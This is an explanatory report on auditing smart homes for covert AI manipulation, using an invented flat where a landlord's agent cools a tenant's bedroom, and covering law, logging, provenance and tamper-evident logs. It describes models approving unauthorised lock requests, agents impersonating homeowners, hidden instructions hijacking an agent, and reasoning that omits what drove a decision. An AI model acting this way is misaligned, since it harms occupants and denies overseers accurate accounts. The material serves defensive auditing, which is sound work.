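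Language models were much better at writing the rules than at applying them. The six configurations correctly converted written policies into the program's format in 28 of 30 first attempts, and got the other two right after one correction. Mistral got all five right the first time, although it had allowed 88% of unauthorised requests when applying the same kind of policy. The models also weakened a policy in all 12 trials that asked them to. A second fixed check blocked all 12 changes because any loosening needs the owner's approval.

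These experiments did not operate any real locks; requests went to a test inbox on one small computer. The models were compressed versions of downloadable ones, so commercial models might do better. The program also trusts the home's main agent, its sensors and whoever wrote the policy. Someone near the door with a stolen phone could make the resident appear to be home, and if the owner forgot to include a condition in the policy, the program would not enforce it.

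Other researchers have also moved the decision outside the model. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) proposed a fixed access policy after studying cases that included a home agent serving both owners and guests. Google has a much simpler rule of the same kind, which bars outside agents from unlocking doors.

A fixed check could protect the tenant's sleep as well as her front door. It might block any lowering of the bedroom's target temperature between 23:00 and 07:00 unless she had approved the change that day. But Zhan and colleagues assume that the device's owner sets the policy and approves any loosening of it. In the flat, the landlord owns the device and could delete the requirement for her approval, though whether he may do so is a legal question.

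### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* lists four conditions that must all be met for the prohibition to apply.

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
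3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose the landlord orders his agent to cool the bedroom until the tenant decides the flat is damp and gives notice. The first condition clearly holds. The second probably does, since the guidelines' examples include subtle physical sensations and background sound that makes people anxious. The third holds if she would otherwise have stayed. The fourth depends on what happens to her next. Losing an affordable home might well be significant harm, but moving to a better flat nearby probably wouldn't be.

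If she only sleeps badly for two weeks, the ban is unlikely to apply, because the harm has to follow from a distorted decision and here it would come directly from the cold. This audit's definition of covert manipulation includes ruined sleep, so an auditor could correctly report manipulation even if no one had broken Article 5. Under the guidelines, authorities should also interpret the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

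In other respects the ban is broader than it first appears. It can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation and the system learned the technique by itself. An agent told to cut the bill and prevent complaints might fall under the ban if it misled the tenant by displaying a false temperature of 20 °C. The ban doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions, or well-meant uses that are unlikely to cause significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* mentions subliminal encouragement to stop smoking as one such use.

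The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A landlord probably can't rely on this exemption, because the guidelines treat any activity that brings a person regular economic benefit as professional. A former partner could rely on it unless what he did was a crime, which the guidelines never treat as purely personal. In either case, the Act still applies to the company that supplied the system. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to the national market surveillance authority, and the tenant wouldn't need the landlord's permission.

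### Landlords, utilities and the police

Housing law is likely to help the tenant more than the AI Act, because it doesn't depend on how the landlord made the room cold. In England, the Protection from Eviction Act 1977 makes it an offence to interfere with a residential occupier's peace or comfort, or persistently withhold services, in order to make them leave. A landlord without that intention can still commit an offence if he has reason to believe his conduct is likely to drive the tenant out. California's Civil Code bars landlords from interrupting a tenant's heating or other utilities to end a tenancy.

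These laws deal with purpose, which is hard to prove, but some housing codes also set a minimum temperature. In New York City, landlords who must supply heat have to keep homes at 62 °F (16.7 °C) or above overnight from October to May. In the invented bedroom, with the heating off from 03:12 and 4 °C outside, the temperature at 06:00 would be a lawful 17.9 °C, but running the extractor fan as well would bring it down to 16.1 °C, below the minimum. After 06:00, the minimum rises to 68 °F (20 °C) in cold weather, so the landlord would be in breach with or without the fan. The tenant could prove this with a thermometer, without having to prove anyone's intent.

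A utility normally gets the right to adjust a thermostat through a contract with whoever enrolled, as in Xcel's scheme in Colorado. A landlord who pays the bill can probably enrol without asking the tenant. The auditor should find the enrolment terms and note how far the utility may move the temperature, at what hours, and whether people at home can override the change.

Police powers are clearer for searching a home than for operating the devices in it. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Chapman v. United States* (1961) that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a tenant's home. In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), it held that one occupant's consent isn't enough when another is present and objects. Both cases concern police entering and searching a home. It would be strange if a landlord who can't let the police search a tenant's bedroom could let them use a speaker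 in it, but neither ruling settles this.

In a related case in 2003, a federal appeals court ruled that the FBI could not compel a company to turn its in-car emergency system into a listening device, because the eavesdropping stopped the system from working for the driver. The ruling left more room for covert use that doesn't interrupt the service. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows warrants for interfering with equipment, but their purpose is to obtain communications or other information. Such a warrant seems unlikely to justify lowering the temperature in someone's bedroom.

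In an emergency, officers can enter a home to protect life without any of this, and they might ask an administrator to unlock a door or silence a siren. The authority table should therefore list the legal basis for any police command, if the auditor can learn it.

### Removing another person's access

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) lets survivors whose abusers can still control their devices send a "device protection request" to the company that manages the accounts. The law came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Connected Devices*. Within two business days of a complete request, the company must either cut off the abuser's access or explain how to remove every account by resetting the device. The reset must not require a password.

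The survivor has to identify the devices and the person, and supply evidence of the abuse, such as a police report, a protective order or a signed statement from a social worker. A conviction isn't required. The survivor also has to show "exclusive legal possession or control" of the device, for example with a divorce decree or a restraining order. The company may not charge a fee, require another account holder's approval, or tell the abuser that it has ended his access. On this last point the law protects survivors better than Google's ordinary removal process does. Amazon's *California Device Protection Request* already gives instructions for applying.

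A company or abuser who breaks this law faces a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each device, and the injured person can sue. It also amends California's rules on protective orders to state that a person can disturb someone's peace through connected devices.

It excludes devices more than ten years old, devices the company no longer supports, and accessories that depend wholly on another device and can't be disconnected separately, so a survivor whose lamp works only through a hub may have to name the hub. A reset may also erase the settings that would have shown an auditor who had access, so she should photograph them first if that is safe.

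The law would probably not help the hypothetical tenant. It covers domestic violence, trafficking, sexual offences and similar crimes, none of which describes a landlord trying to get rid of a tenant. It could apply to a former partner who had abused her and kept a login, but she would have to show that she alone had legal possession or control of a thermostat that belongs to her landlord. Her tenancy agreement might be enough, since the law accepts documents that indicate exclusive use, but the landlord's login would weaken her case.

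The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1000 (Ashby)* describes an earlier bill that used a different test. A survivor could qualify by being the device's sole owner, by having sole legal possession or control of it, or by showing that it was a fixture in a home the abuser had no legal right to enter. The last option would have suited a tenant with a violent former partner, because she would not have had to prove who owned or controlled the thermostat.

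### Owner or occupant

These laws leave open who should prevail when a device's owner and the person living with it disagree and neither has committed a crime.

The owner's best argument for control is that he is responsible for the property. If a tenant turns off the heating in January and goes away, the pipes may burst and flood the flat below, and the landlord will have to deal with it. He also needs to maintain the devices and keep them secure between tenancies. A manufacturer can verify who holds an account far more easily than who lives at an address. If it gave control to anyone who claimed to live there, a stranger could gain control of the locks with a convincing phone call. A rule in favour of occupants might also give a man control of a house owned by the woman who fled him, if he still lives there.

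The occupant's best argument for control is that she bears the effects. She can't recover lost sleep the way a landlord can recover the cost of damaged pipes through insurance. Housing law already separates ownership from control, since a landlord can't enter a rented home whenever he likes. Remote access lets him adjust the controls in her bedroom at night from his phone, which he could never have done in person. He can also see her commands in the app, while she may be unable to see his. Verification is difficult but possible, and California now expects companies to assess documents and act within two business days.

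The occupant has the better claim to control anything that changes the rooms she lives in. The owner could still do most of what he needs to, such as keeping a minimum temperature that protects the pipes, receiving alerts about fire and leaks, and replacing faulty equipment after giving notice, as long as she can see each command he sends. The case of the woman who fled is a good reason to let courts override this rule, but it does little to justify giving every absent owner control of an occupied bedroom.

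Homes often have several occupants, which poses a harder problem. If two flatmates disagree about the heating, both live with the result, and the system can't determine from their account roles which of them is being unreasonable. Fixed limits on night-time changes and a visible record of who made each one would at least prevent either flatmate from changing the heating secretly.

If the auditor applied this rule to the flat, the landlord could control the bedroom heating only to keep the room warm enough for the tenant and protect the pipes. He could turn the heating up during a freeze, for example. A command at 03:12 that let an occupied bedroom go cold would exceed his authority, whether he sent it himself, scheduled it or let the agent choose it.

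## What the logs record

A log is a time-ordered record of commands, device states and access. In the invented flat, the auditor reads the logs to find out whether a person or program set the thermostat to let the bedroom cool, and under whose login. Companies mostly design household logs to help owners check on their homes, and the logs often leave out what an auditor needs.

### The fields of an entry

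Suppose a resident asks an AI agent at 10 p.m. to heat the bedroom to 20 °C. The table compares a complete log entry for that command with the kind of line an app typically shows.

| Field | Complete entry | Typical entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 22:00:04, one hour ahead of UTC, by the hub's clock | 22:00 |
| Device | Bedroom thermostat, with its serial number | Bedroom thermostat |
| Old and new state | Target raised from 18 to 20 °C | Set to 20 °C |
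| Authenticated originator | The agent's own credential, acting for the resident's account | The account holder's name |
| Basis of authority | The resident sleeps in this room and may change its heating | Missing |
| Input that prompted the agent | Her request word for word, and the readings the agent had | Missing |
| Software version | Versions of the model, agent, hub and thermostat | Missing |
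| Device's confirmation | The thermostat reported the new target at 22:00:06 | Missing |

A log entry that omits the old state can hide the direction of a change, since "set to 16 °C" could mean a drop from 20 °C or a rise from 15 °C. Two records of the same command can also look like two events an hour apart if they omit the time zone.

The system authenticates an originator by checking a credential, not by copying a name from the message. Without that check, one agent could claim to speak for the homeowner, as agents did in the door-lock experiments. The basis of authority is harder to record automatically, because a hub cannot determine what a tenancy agreement allows. But the log can record which permission the system relied on, and the auditor can compare that with the authority table.

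The logged input has to include sensor readings as well as the request, because the same request can lead to different commands on different nights. An auditor who wants to repeat the agent's decision also needs to know which model version made it. The confirmation shows only that the thermostat accepted the target temperature, not that the room got warmer.

Complete entries intrude on the resident's privacy because they contain her words and a record of when she moved about her bedroom, and the landlord of the flat could read them. A system could reduce the intrusion by deleting her words and the sensor readings after a few weeks and keeping the other fields for longer.

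### A single line in a robot vacuum's log

In 2025, engineer Harishankar Narayanan reported that the maker of his iLife A11 robot vacuum had disabled it remotely. He had noticed that the machine constantly sent data to the manufacturer, so he blocked the addresses receiving it but left the update servers reachable. The vacuum stopped working a few days later.

Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* reports that technicians at a service centre then switched the vacuum on and found nothing wrong. It worked at home for a few days and then failed again. After several rounds of this, the centre turned it away as out of warranty.

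Narayanan took the vacuum apart and found a debugging connection that gave him full control without a password. In the logs he found what he took to be a "kill" command, logged at the exact moment the vacuum stopped. When he reversed the command and restarted the vacuum, it worked. He also found remote-control software, which he believed could have acted as an off switch, according to Polskie Radio's *Chinese robot vacuum bricked after blocking data, engineer says in privacy row*.

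The timing and the recovery are fairly good evidence that this command disabled the vacuum, but much weaker evidence of who sent it and why. Both news reports rely on Narayanan's account, and neither includes a reply from the maker. On a social network for Linux developers, someone replying to a post by corbet objected that everything depended on how Narayanan had interpreted a single log line. Narayanan left open whether the command was a deliberate punishment or automatic enforcement.

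A program on the vacuum itself might have issued the shutdown command after failing to reach the blocked servers for long enough. This would also explain why the vacuum worked at the service centre, where technicians reset its software and connected it to an open network. An authenticated record of the command's source in the log entry would have shown whether it came from the vacuum or from outside.

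### What the main platforms keep

The auditor needs to know what each platform records before drawing conclusions from a gap in its logs. For the flat, the most important difference between platforms is whether the logs show which commands the landlord sent himself and which his agent sent through his account.

| Record | Separates a person from an agent on their account? | Who can read it | Who can delete it |
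|---|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant | Only if the agent has its own account | People with a login | Administrators |
| Matter lock events | No, they identify a controller | Controllers with access to the lock | Nobody entry by entry, but new events overwrite old ones |
| Google Home history | Google could, but the visible history needs testing | Administrators, and Members with the "Activity" permission | The account holder, through Google's activity controls |
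| Amazon Alexa history | Not reliably | The account holder | The account holder |
| Apple Home history | Not if the agent works through the person's device | People who share the home, depending on its settings | The home's owner |

Home Assistant has the most useful record of the five. It attaches a "context" to each event, containing an identifier, the identifier of the event that led to it, and the user's identifier if there is one. If a motion sensor starts an automation that switches on a lamp, an auditor can follow these identifiers from the lamp back to the sensor. An agent connects with a token from somebody's account, so its commands carry that person's identifier and can be mistaken for theirs. The landlord could avoid this by creating a separate account for the agent, which takes a few minutes.

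Home Assistant links a device's new state to a command only if the device reports that state within about five seconds. If a battery-powered radiator valve reports later, it can appear in the log to have changed by itself.

By default, Home Assistant deletes detailed history after ten days. It keeps hourly averages of many sensor readings for longer, but these don't show who changed anything. If the flat used this setting, an auditor who arrived at the end of the fortnight would find no detailed history for the first four nights. A tenant who suspects manipulation should ask for a copy of the records early, if that is safe.

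In Matter, a lock creates an event each time it locks or unlocks. The event lists the type of source, such as manual, keypad, schedule or remote. For a remote command, it also includes the controller's number. As in Matter's access lists, this number doesn't distinguish a phone from an agent that uses the same hub. A thermostat can optionally store whether the latest change to its target temperature was manual, scheduled or external, but the next change overwrites this record.

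On Google's platform, the agent can both read the history and add to it. In an example from Tom's Guide, a person asks it "What happened while I was out?" The answer is the agent's summary of the log, so the auditor should read the log entries directly.

Google can probably distinguish the landlord's agent from his phone, since he has to authorise the agent separately, but the history in the app may not show the difference. The auditor can test this in five minutes by having the landlord switch on a lamp from his phone, then asking the agent to do the same, and comparing the two entries.

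Amazon's Alexa keeps one history of spoken requests and another of device activity. The account holder can play back recordings of spoken requests, which can help identify who made them, but a command from another app or service has no voice to recognise. Apple's history covers locks, garage doors, alarms and contact sensors for about a month. It leaves out thermostats, so on Apple's platform the cold bedroom would produce no entry, whoever caused it.

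### From events to causes

Even a log that covers every device may not show why anything happened. *Fear and Logging in the Internet of Things* (Wang, Hassan and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a system called ProvThings, examined the logs of several home platforms. The log from one platform, Iris, showed that a camera detected motion at 11:13 and a light came on at 11:14. Nothing in the log connected the two events, so although most people would guess that the motion triggered the light, someone could have switched it on with a phone.

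A provenance record is a log that links each action to the events and commands that caused it. ProvThings created one for Samsung's SmartThings platform.

1. A program reads the code of the home's apps, and of the software that represents each device in Samsung's cloud. It looks for instructions that handle sensitive information or can change something important, such as the state of a door lock.
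2. It adds code at those points to report each instruction as it runs. Ignoring everything else keeps the record small.
3. A collector combines the reports into a graph. The graph contains pieces of data, such as a motion event, actions, such as switching on a light, and the apps or devices responsible for them.
4. An investigator starts from the symptom and follows the links backwards.

In one example, a kitchen light came on because a motion event from a particular sensor triggered an app's rule. People with technical skills can query the graph of these events directly or write policies that act on it, and a simpler app presents the findings to everyone else.

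Wang and colleagues tested ProvThings on 26 known attacks, and it correctly reconstructed all of them. Other researchers had already described these attacks, so the result is weaker evidence of how well ProvThings would handle new ones. It added about 5% to the response time of physical devices and needed 260 kilobytes of storage a day, or about 95 megabytes a year. Lack of space is therefore a poor reason for a platform to keep no record of causes.

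The design of ProvThings assumes that Samsung's cloud is trustworthy and that nobody has taken over the devices. ProvThings also doesn't record commands that bypass the platform. If the thermostat's maker changed the temperature through its own connection, the graph would show the new temperature but not what caused it.

False information can enter at the start of the chain too. Alam and Wang (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement*, imagine a burglar who uses equipment outside a house to fake a motion event. The event puts the house into "home" mode, which turns on a light, and the light triggers a window to open. An investigator could follow the graph from the window back to the motion event, but would need other evidence, such as a camera recording, to find out that nobody had moved.

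A graph of software events also omits the effects that one device has on another through the air. In the flat, it would link the extractor fan to the humidity reading that started it, but not to the humidifier that had raised the humidity.

### Learning what is normal

In *IoTDots* (2018), Babun, Sikder and colleagues also added reporting code to SmartThings apps, but used the results to look for unusual behaviour. They collected 84,209 records in seven days from 22 devices and 10 people in an office. That is about 12,000 records a day, far more than an auditor could read.

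Their software describes the office at each moment as a string of ones and zeros, such as 1 for a light that is on and 0 for a door that is closed. It then counts how often each state follows another. The probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* is

P(i→j) = N(i→j) / N(i)

where N(i→j) is the number of times *j* followed *i*, and N(i) is the number of times the office left state *i*. A very unlikely change is a reason to investigate.

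In one test activity, which closely resembled the cold bedroom, an authorised user lowered a thermostat from home on the night before a meeting. The software classified this activity with 98.7% accuracy and a false positive rate of 6.7%. At that rate, if it ran once an hour in a home where nothing was wrong, it would raise about eleven false alarms a week.

The study's summary gives an average accuracy of over 98% for user activities, but the detailed results for the five activities average 96.8%. Accuracy was lowest, at about 94% and 95%, for the two activities that depended on people's movements at unusual times. It fell as low as 86% for these two when more people were present. An auditor should expect lower accuracy in a shared flat than in the home of someone living alone.

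Babun and colleagues also tried to detect tampered devices by comparing each device with others that should agree with it. If a motion sensor detects someone but the lamp it controls stays dark, one of them probably has a problem. The method was almost perfect when two of the 22 devices were compromised, but got much worse once more than ten were, because too few uncompromised devices were left for comparison.

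The method has two weaknesses for a case like the tenant's. First, it reduces a temperature to one digit, which shows only whether it is above or below a threshold that the user chose. If the threshold were 15 °C, a fall from 20 to 16 °C would not show up in the data. Second, repetition makes an action look normal. Suppose the heating dropped on four of the fourteen occasions when the flat left its usual night-time state. The probability of that change would be 4/14, or 29%, which is hardly suspicious. To avoid this, the software would need to learn from data recorded before the interference began.

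Samsung has since retired the system that ran the apps in both studies, so anyone installing either prototype in a home today would have to rebuild it first. Both prototypes also need the apps' code, which many companies don't publish.

### Records for AI agents

Much of the later research on provenance in connected devices is about tracing data rather than explaining decisions. *Security Approaches for Data Provenance in the Internet of Things* (Faraj, Megías and Garcia-Alfaro, 2024) reviews 40 papers selected from 2,706 search results, with a particular interest in sensor networks. It focuses mainly on whether a reading arrived unaltered and which devices passed it along. This information would help to show that a bedroom temperature reading was genuine, but not why an agent responded by turning down the heating.

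Developers of AI agents have begun to work on that question. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza and colleagues (2025) added an agent's prompts, the model's responses and the resulting actions to the kind of graph that ProvThings used. They designed this graph for scientific computing, but its structure would suit a home. It could link the thermostat's new target to the agent's command, and that command to the landlord's instruction and the sensor readings the agent used.

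OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, has published common names for the details of an agent's work, including the model it used and the tools it called. An auditor can use these to combine records from different companies. But the project's 2025 guidance was to leave the text of prompts and responses out of the record unless someone chose to include it, because the text may be sensitive. The landlord's instruction could therefore be missing from a log kept exactly as the guidance recommended.

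The Model Context Protocol, which connects the landlord's agent to the home, recommends but doesn't require that apps log their use of tools for audit. It also doesn't require anyone to record whether the sender of a command had the right to issue it. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have worked on a general standard for logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970.

### The agent's stated reason

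Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and most will explain an action afterwards if asked. Either account can leave out something that affected the decision, so an auditor can't treat a sentence such as "I lowered the bedroom temperature to save energy" as proof that the system did or did not manipulate someone.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models test questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, and answering test questions isn't the same as running a home. But the result shows that written reasoning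 can look complete while omitting something that affected the answer.

An explanation the agent gives the next morning is even weaker evidence. If the agent has no access to the earlier session, as may be the case, it can only construct a plausible reason from the records it can see. If someone hijacked it with hidden instructions, those instructions could also have included an innocent explanation to repeat.

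The agent's stated reason is a useful lead because the auditor can check it. If the agent wrote that the bedroom was empty, the motion sensor's record should show no movement. The auditor can also run the agent again with everything the same except that the sensor now detects someone. If the agent still turns the heating down, the empty room was probably not the reason, though one run isn't enough to establish this.

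### The entries in the flat

On four of the five cold nights, the hub's log records a change at 03:12 to the bedroom thermostat's target, from 20 to 16 °C. Each entry carries the agent's credential. The agent's own records show that the landlord had earlier instructed it to save energy.

When it is 4 °C outside, the bedroom would take nearly six hours to cool from 20 to 16 °C, so until about nine in the morning the new target would have the same effect as turning the heating off. The new target is therefore a likely cause of the cold on those four nights. The entries make a faulty boiler or a forgotten timer much less likely, and they show that nobody used the tenant's login to make the change.

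The entries don't show whether the landlord wanted the tenant to be cold or knew what the agent was doing at 03:12. The energy-saving instruction could be sincere or an excuse. The credential identifies only the agent's connection, so the auditor still has to check whether anyone else could have used it.

The log leaves out the readings the agent had when it sent each command, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent had evidence that someone was asleep in the room. It also leaves out the model version. The auditor should ask the agent's provider for both, and for the records of the nine nights when the bedroom stayed warm. On those nights the agent may have considered turning the heating down and decided against it, or it may not have run at all. A log that lists only commands looks the same in either case, but the difference could show what the agent was responding to.

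The log has no entry for the fifth cold night. Someone may have deleted the entry, the command may have reached the thermostat by a route the hub doesn't record, or something other than the thermostat may have cooled the room.

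## How to tell whether a log has been altered

The landlord administers the hub that produced the log with no entry for the fifth cold night. He could have deleted an entry for that night without leaving a trace in the log, and he could have changed the four entries that remain. A log kept by the party under audit is therefore weak evidence in that party's favour, but it can be good evidence against them, since few people forge records that make them look worse.

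Passwords don't protect a log from its own administrator. A tamper-evident log is built so that people can detect later deletions or changes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) accept that it may be impossible to stop an insider from tampering, and try to guarantee that somebody can detect it.

### Hashes and chains

A hash function is a calculation that turns any amount of data into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one log entry or a year of them. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who saved a log's hash in March can therefore check in June whether those entries have changed, without keeping a copy of them.

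The saved hash has to be kept where the suspect can't change it. If the hub stores it beside the log, the landlord can delete an entry, recalculate the hash and replace the old one.

Because a log keeps growing, it is convenient to build each new hash on the one before. This is a hash chain:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ H(entry i))

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the chain's value after entry i, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The latest value depends on every earlier entry and on their order. If somebody deletes entry 300 from a log of 1,000, every value from that point on changes, and the last value no longer matches a copy of it saved elsewhere.

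A chain works well for a single flat, but it is slow to check in a large log, because proving that one entry is present means checking every later entry. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the size of such a proof at about 800 MB. A company that kept one log for many homes would need a method with shorter proofs.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one, called the root, remains. In a log of eight entries, the hub hashes each entry, then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this step to get two hashes, then the root.

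To prove that entry 4 is in the log, the hub sends the entry and three hashes: one for entry 3, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 4, combines the result with those three in order, and compares the final hash with a root saved earlier.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of one million entries has about 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so the proof for one entry needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 640 bytes. The proof contains no readable information about the other 999,999 entries, so a company could use it to show a tenant a command sent to her thermostat without showing her what happened in other customers' homes.

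Suppose entry 4 is a command sent at 03:12, and the landlord deletes it. Each later entry moves up one place, with these results.

| Hash | Entries it covered | Entries it covers now | Still matches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Yes |
| Second pair | 3, 4 | 3, 5 | No |
| Third pair | 5, 6 | 6, 7 | No |
| Fourth pair | 7, 8 | 8 | No |
| First half | 1–4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | No |
| Second half | 5–8 | 6, 7, 8 | No |
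| Root | 1–8 | The seven that remain | No |

An auditor who had saved only the root would know that something had changed but not where. If the auditor had also saved the pair hashes, they could see that the first altered entry was 3 or 4.

### A signed summary, kept by someone else

The hub can put the root, the number of entries and the time into a short summary and sign it with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature prevents the tenant from inventing a summary and makes it hard for the landlord to deny that his hub issued the one she has.

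A signed summary of the log doesn't prevent the person who controls the hub from deleting an entry and having the hub sign a new summary. To detect that, someone else needs a copy of the old summary, which could be kept on the tenant's phone or with a friend. For a service that proves when documents existed, Crosby and Wallach suggest printing the summaries in a newspaper.

A summary reveals almost nothing about the log's contents, so the landlord could give one to a tenant who isn't allowed to read the log. An auditor could later use that summary to check the landlord's records.

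### Consistency proofs and witnesses

Friday's root will differ from Monday's even if the hub hasn't altered any earlier events, because the log has grown. A consistency proof shows that Friday's log begins with everything in Monday's. In Crosby and Wallach's example, the old summary covers three events and the new one covers seven. The operator sends five hashes, covering events 1 and 2 together, event 3, event 4, events 5 and 6 together, and event 7. The auditor calculates the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match the signed summaries, nobody has changed the first three events.

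An operator can still cheat by keeping two logs. For example, a cloud service could show the tenant a log in which the landlord's agent turned down the heating, and show the landlord one in which the tenant turned it down. Each log is complete and properly signed, and passes every test that its reader can run alone. The tenant and landlord can detect the deception only if they compare summaries. If both summaries cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the operator's signatures prove that it kept two versions.

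Outside witnesses make this comparison routine by collecting summaries from several people and demanding consistency proofs between them. Crosby and Wallach require everyone who adds an event to pass on the resulting summary immediately, and they assume at least one auditor is honest. The operator could instead publish its summaries where everyone sees the same ones.

Crosby and Wallach point out that if an operator knows that nobody will check a summary, they can tamper with the events it covers without being caught. Witnesses can save effort by checking summaries at random, but this works best against people who tamper often. If a witness checks one summary in ten, someone who tampers with five has a 59% chance of escaping detection (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), while someone who tampers with 30 has a 4% chance.

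The tree can also prove that a search result is complete, so an auditor who asks for every command to the bedroom thermostat can check that the operator left none out. Whoever adds an event can flag it, and each hash higher in the tree records whether any event below it is flagged. The operator returns the flagged events, along with hashes showing that the omitted branches contain none. The same method allows routine deletion, such as Home Assistant's after ten days. The operator deletes old entries but keeps the hashes needed to prove that none of them were flagged for keeping.

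The method is fast enough for a home. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, enough for more than 12,000 offices like the one in the *IoTDots* study. They reported more than 8,000 audits a second in their slides. The method is also used on a large scale outside the home. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same kind of tree, as Nordberg noted in *Auditable logs?* (2014).

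### A notary for small devices

A smart light bulb has little room to store a growing hash tree and may be offline for hours. For such devices, Koisser and Sadeghi (2023), in *Accountability of Things*, assign most of the work to a trusted third party called a notary. They suggest that a manufacturer or regulator could fill this role.

Koisser and Sadeghi consider an attacker who wants to hide an event that a device has already logged. The attacker may be an insider with authorised access, such as a landlord with an administrator account, or someone who has taken over the device. They assume that the attacker can't forge signatures, find two inputs with the same hash or break encrypted connections, and that the notary is honest.

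The scheme works as follows.

1. A device logs an event and sends the notary the entry's hash and time. The entry itself stays on the device.
2. If the event involved another device, the first device also sends that device a full copy of the entry.
3. At the end of each hour, the notary builds a tree from the hashes it has received and publishes the root.
4. The other device asks the notary for a receipt, which contains the hashes needed to prove that the entry is in the tree.
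5. An investigator later copies the log from the first device, rebuilds the tree and compares the roots.

Receipts are useful when one side of an exchange destroys its records. If the hub sent the thermostat a command to lower its target temperature, the thermostat could keep a copy of the hub's log entry and a receipt for it, which would survive even if someone deleted the entry from the hub. In the hypothetical flat, though, the landlord also owns the thermostat and could reset it, so a receipt on the tenant's phone would be safer.

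An entry's place in the notary's tree depends on its time, to the millisecond, so deleting an entry leaves a gap without moving the others. The notary also divides the hour into 4,096 slots of about 0.9 seconds and keeps 16 bits from each slot's hash, choosing the positions of those bits in secret. If the root doesn't match, these bits show which slots have changed. An attacker who alters one entry has a 1 in 65,536 chance of hiding which slot changed, but the root still won't match.

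An attacker might also disconnect a device, edit entries it hasn't yet reported, and reconnect it. To make such edits detectable, the device stores only the latest value of a hash chain, overwriting each value with the next. An attacker who takes over the device can't rebuild the chain from an earlier point, so an edited batch of entries fails the notary's check. The device must also send a final chain value for each hour, which reveals whether someone has deleted the last few entries.

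Koisser and Sadeghi tested a prototype of the notary, written in Python, on a 64-core server with 256 GB of memory.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Entries added | 718,703 a second |
| Receipts produced, with the trees in memory | About 4.5 million a second |
| Time to finish a tree of one million entries | 9.8 milliseconds |
| Long-term storage | 8,240 bytes per device per hour, or about 69 MB a year |
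| Temporary memory for a tree of one million entries | 94.6 MB |

These results suggest that one notary could serve a great many homes. They provide less evidence about the devices, because Koisser and Sadeghi calculated that each entry requires two extra hashes on a device but did not report timing this work on one.

The notary's storage is fixed, so it suits busy devices better than quiet ones. It is less than 1% of the log that Koisser and Sadeghi use for comparison, which has 10,000 entries an hour at 200 bytes each. A thermostat that logged 20 such entries an hour would produce only 4,000 bytes, about half of what the notary would store to protect them. Koisser and Sadeghi propose skipping the empty slots, which would remove most of this waste.

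The claim that the notary learns nothing except the time of each entry seems too strong for a home. A thermostat can produce only a few different entries, so a curious notary could hash every likely one, such as "target 16 °C", and see which hash matches. Including a random number in each entry would prevent this. The times alone could still reveal when somebody gets up at night.

The notary must also have no stake in the dispute. Harishankar Narayanan suspected that his robot vacuum's maker had disabled it remotely, so a notary run by that maker would not have reassured him. Outside witnesses would suit his case better, because he wouldn't have to trust the company that keeps the log.

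An attacker can also delete the device's entire log. Koisser and Sadeghi don't claim to prevent this, but a missing log is easy to notice, and any receipts that other devices hold remain valid.

### Signed camera footage

Cameras can protect video in much the same way. The *Media Signing Specification* (2026) from ONVIF, an industry body that writes standards for security cameras, describes how a camera can sign video as it produces it.

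Compressed video consists of short groups of frames, each starting with a complete picture followed by frames that mostly record changes. The camera hashes every frame together with the hash of that first picture. It then collects the results in a small document with the time and a hash from the previous group, so that nobody can reorder the groups unnoticed. It signs the document and inserts it into the video, where ordinary players ignore it. For groups longer than five seconds, the specification recommends signing them in parts.

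A video player checks a recording by recalculating its hashes and verifying the signature. It must get the manufacturer's root certificate, which is used to verify the camera's key, from a trusted source outside the video. The player then labels the video as authentic, authentic with parts missing, not authentic or not signed.

Support for signed video is still limited. ONVIF (2026) announced a release candidate of the standard in August and expects to finish it at the end of the year. Until then, according to ONVIF's FAQ *Media Signing Add-on*, no product can claim to conform. The standard covers live video in two common formats, H.264 and H.265, but not sound. Some Axis cameras can already sign video, as the company's developer page *Signed Video* explains, but someone has to switch the feature on. Unsigned footage from one of these cameras may therefore mean only that the feature was off.

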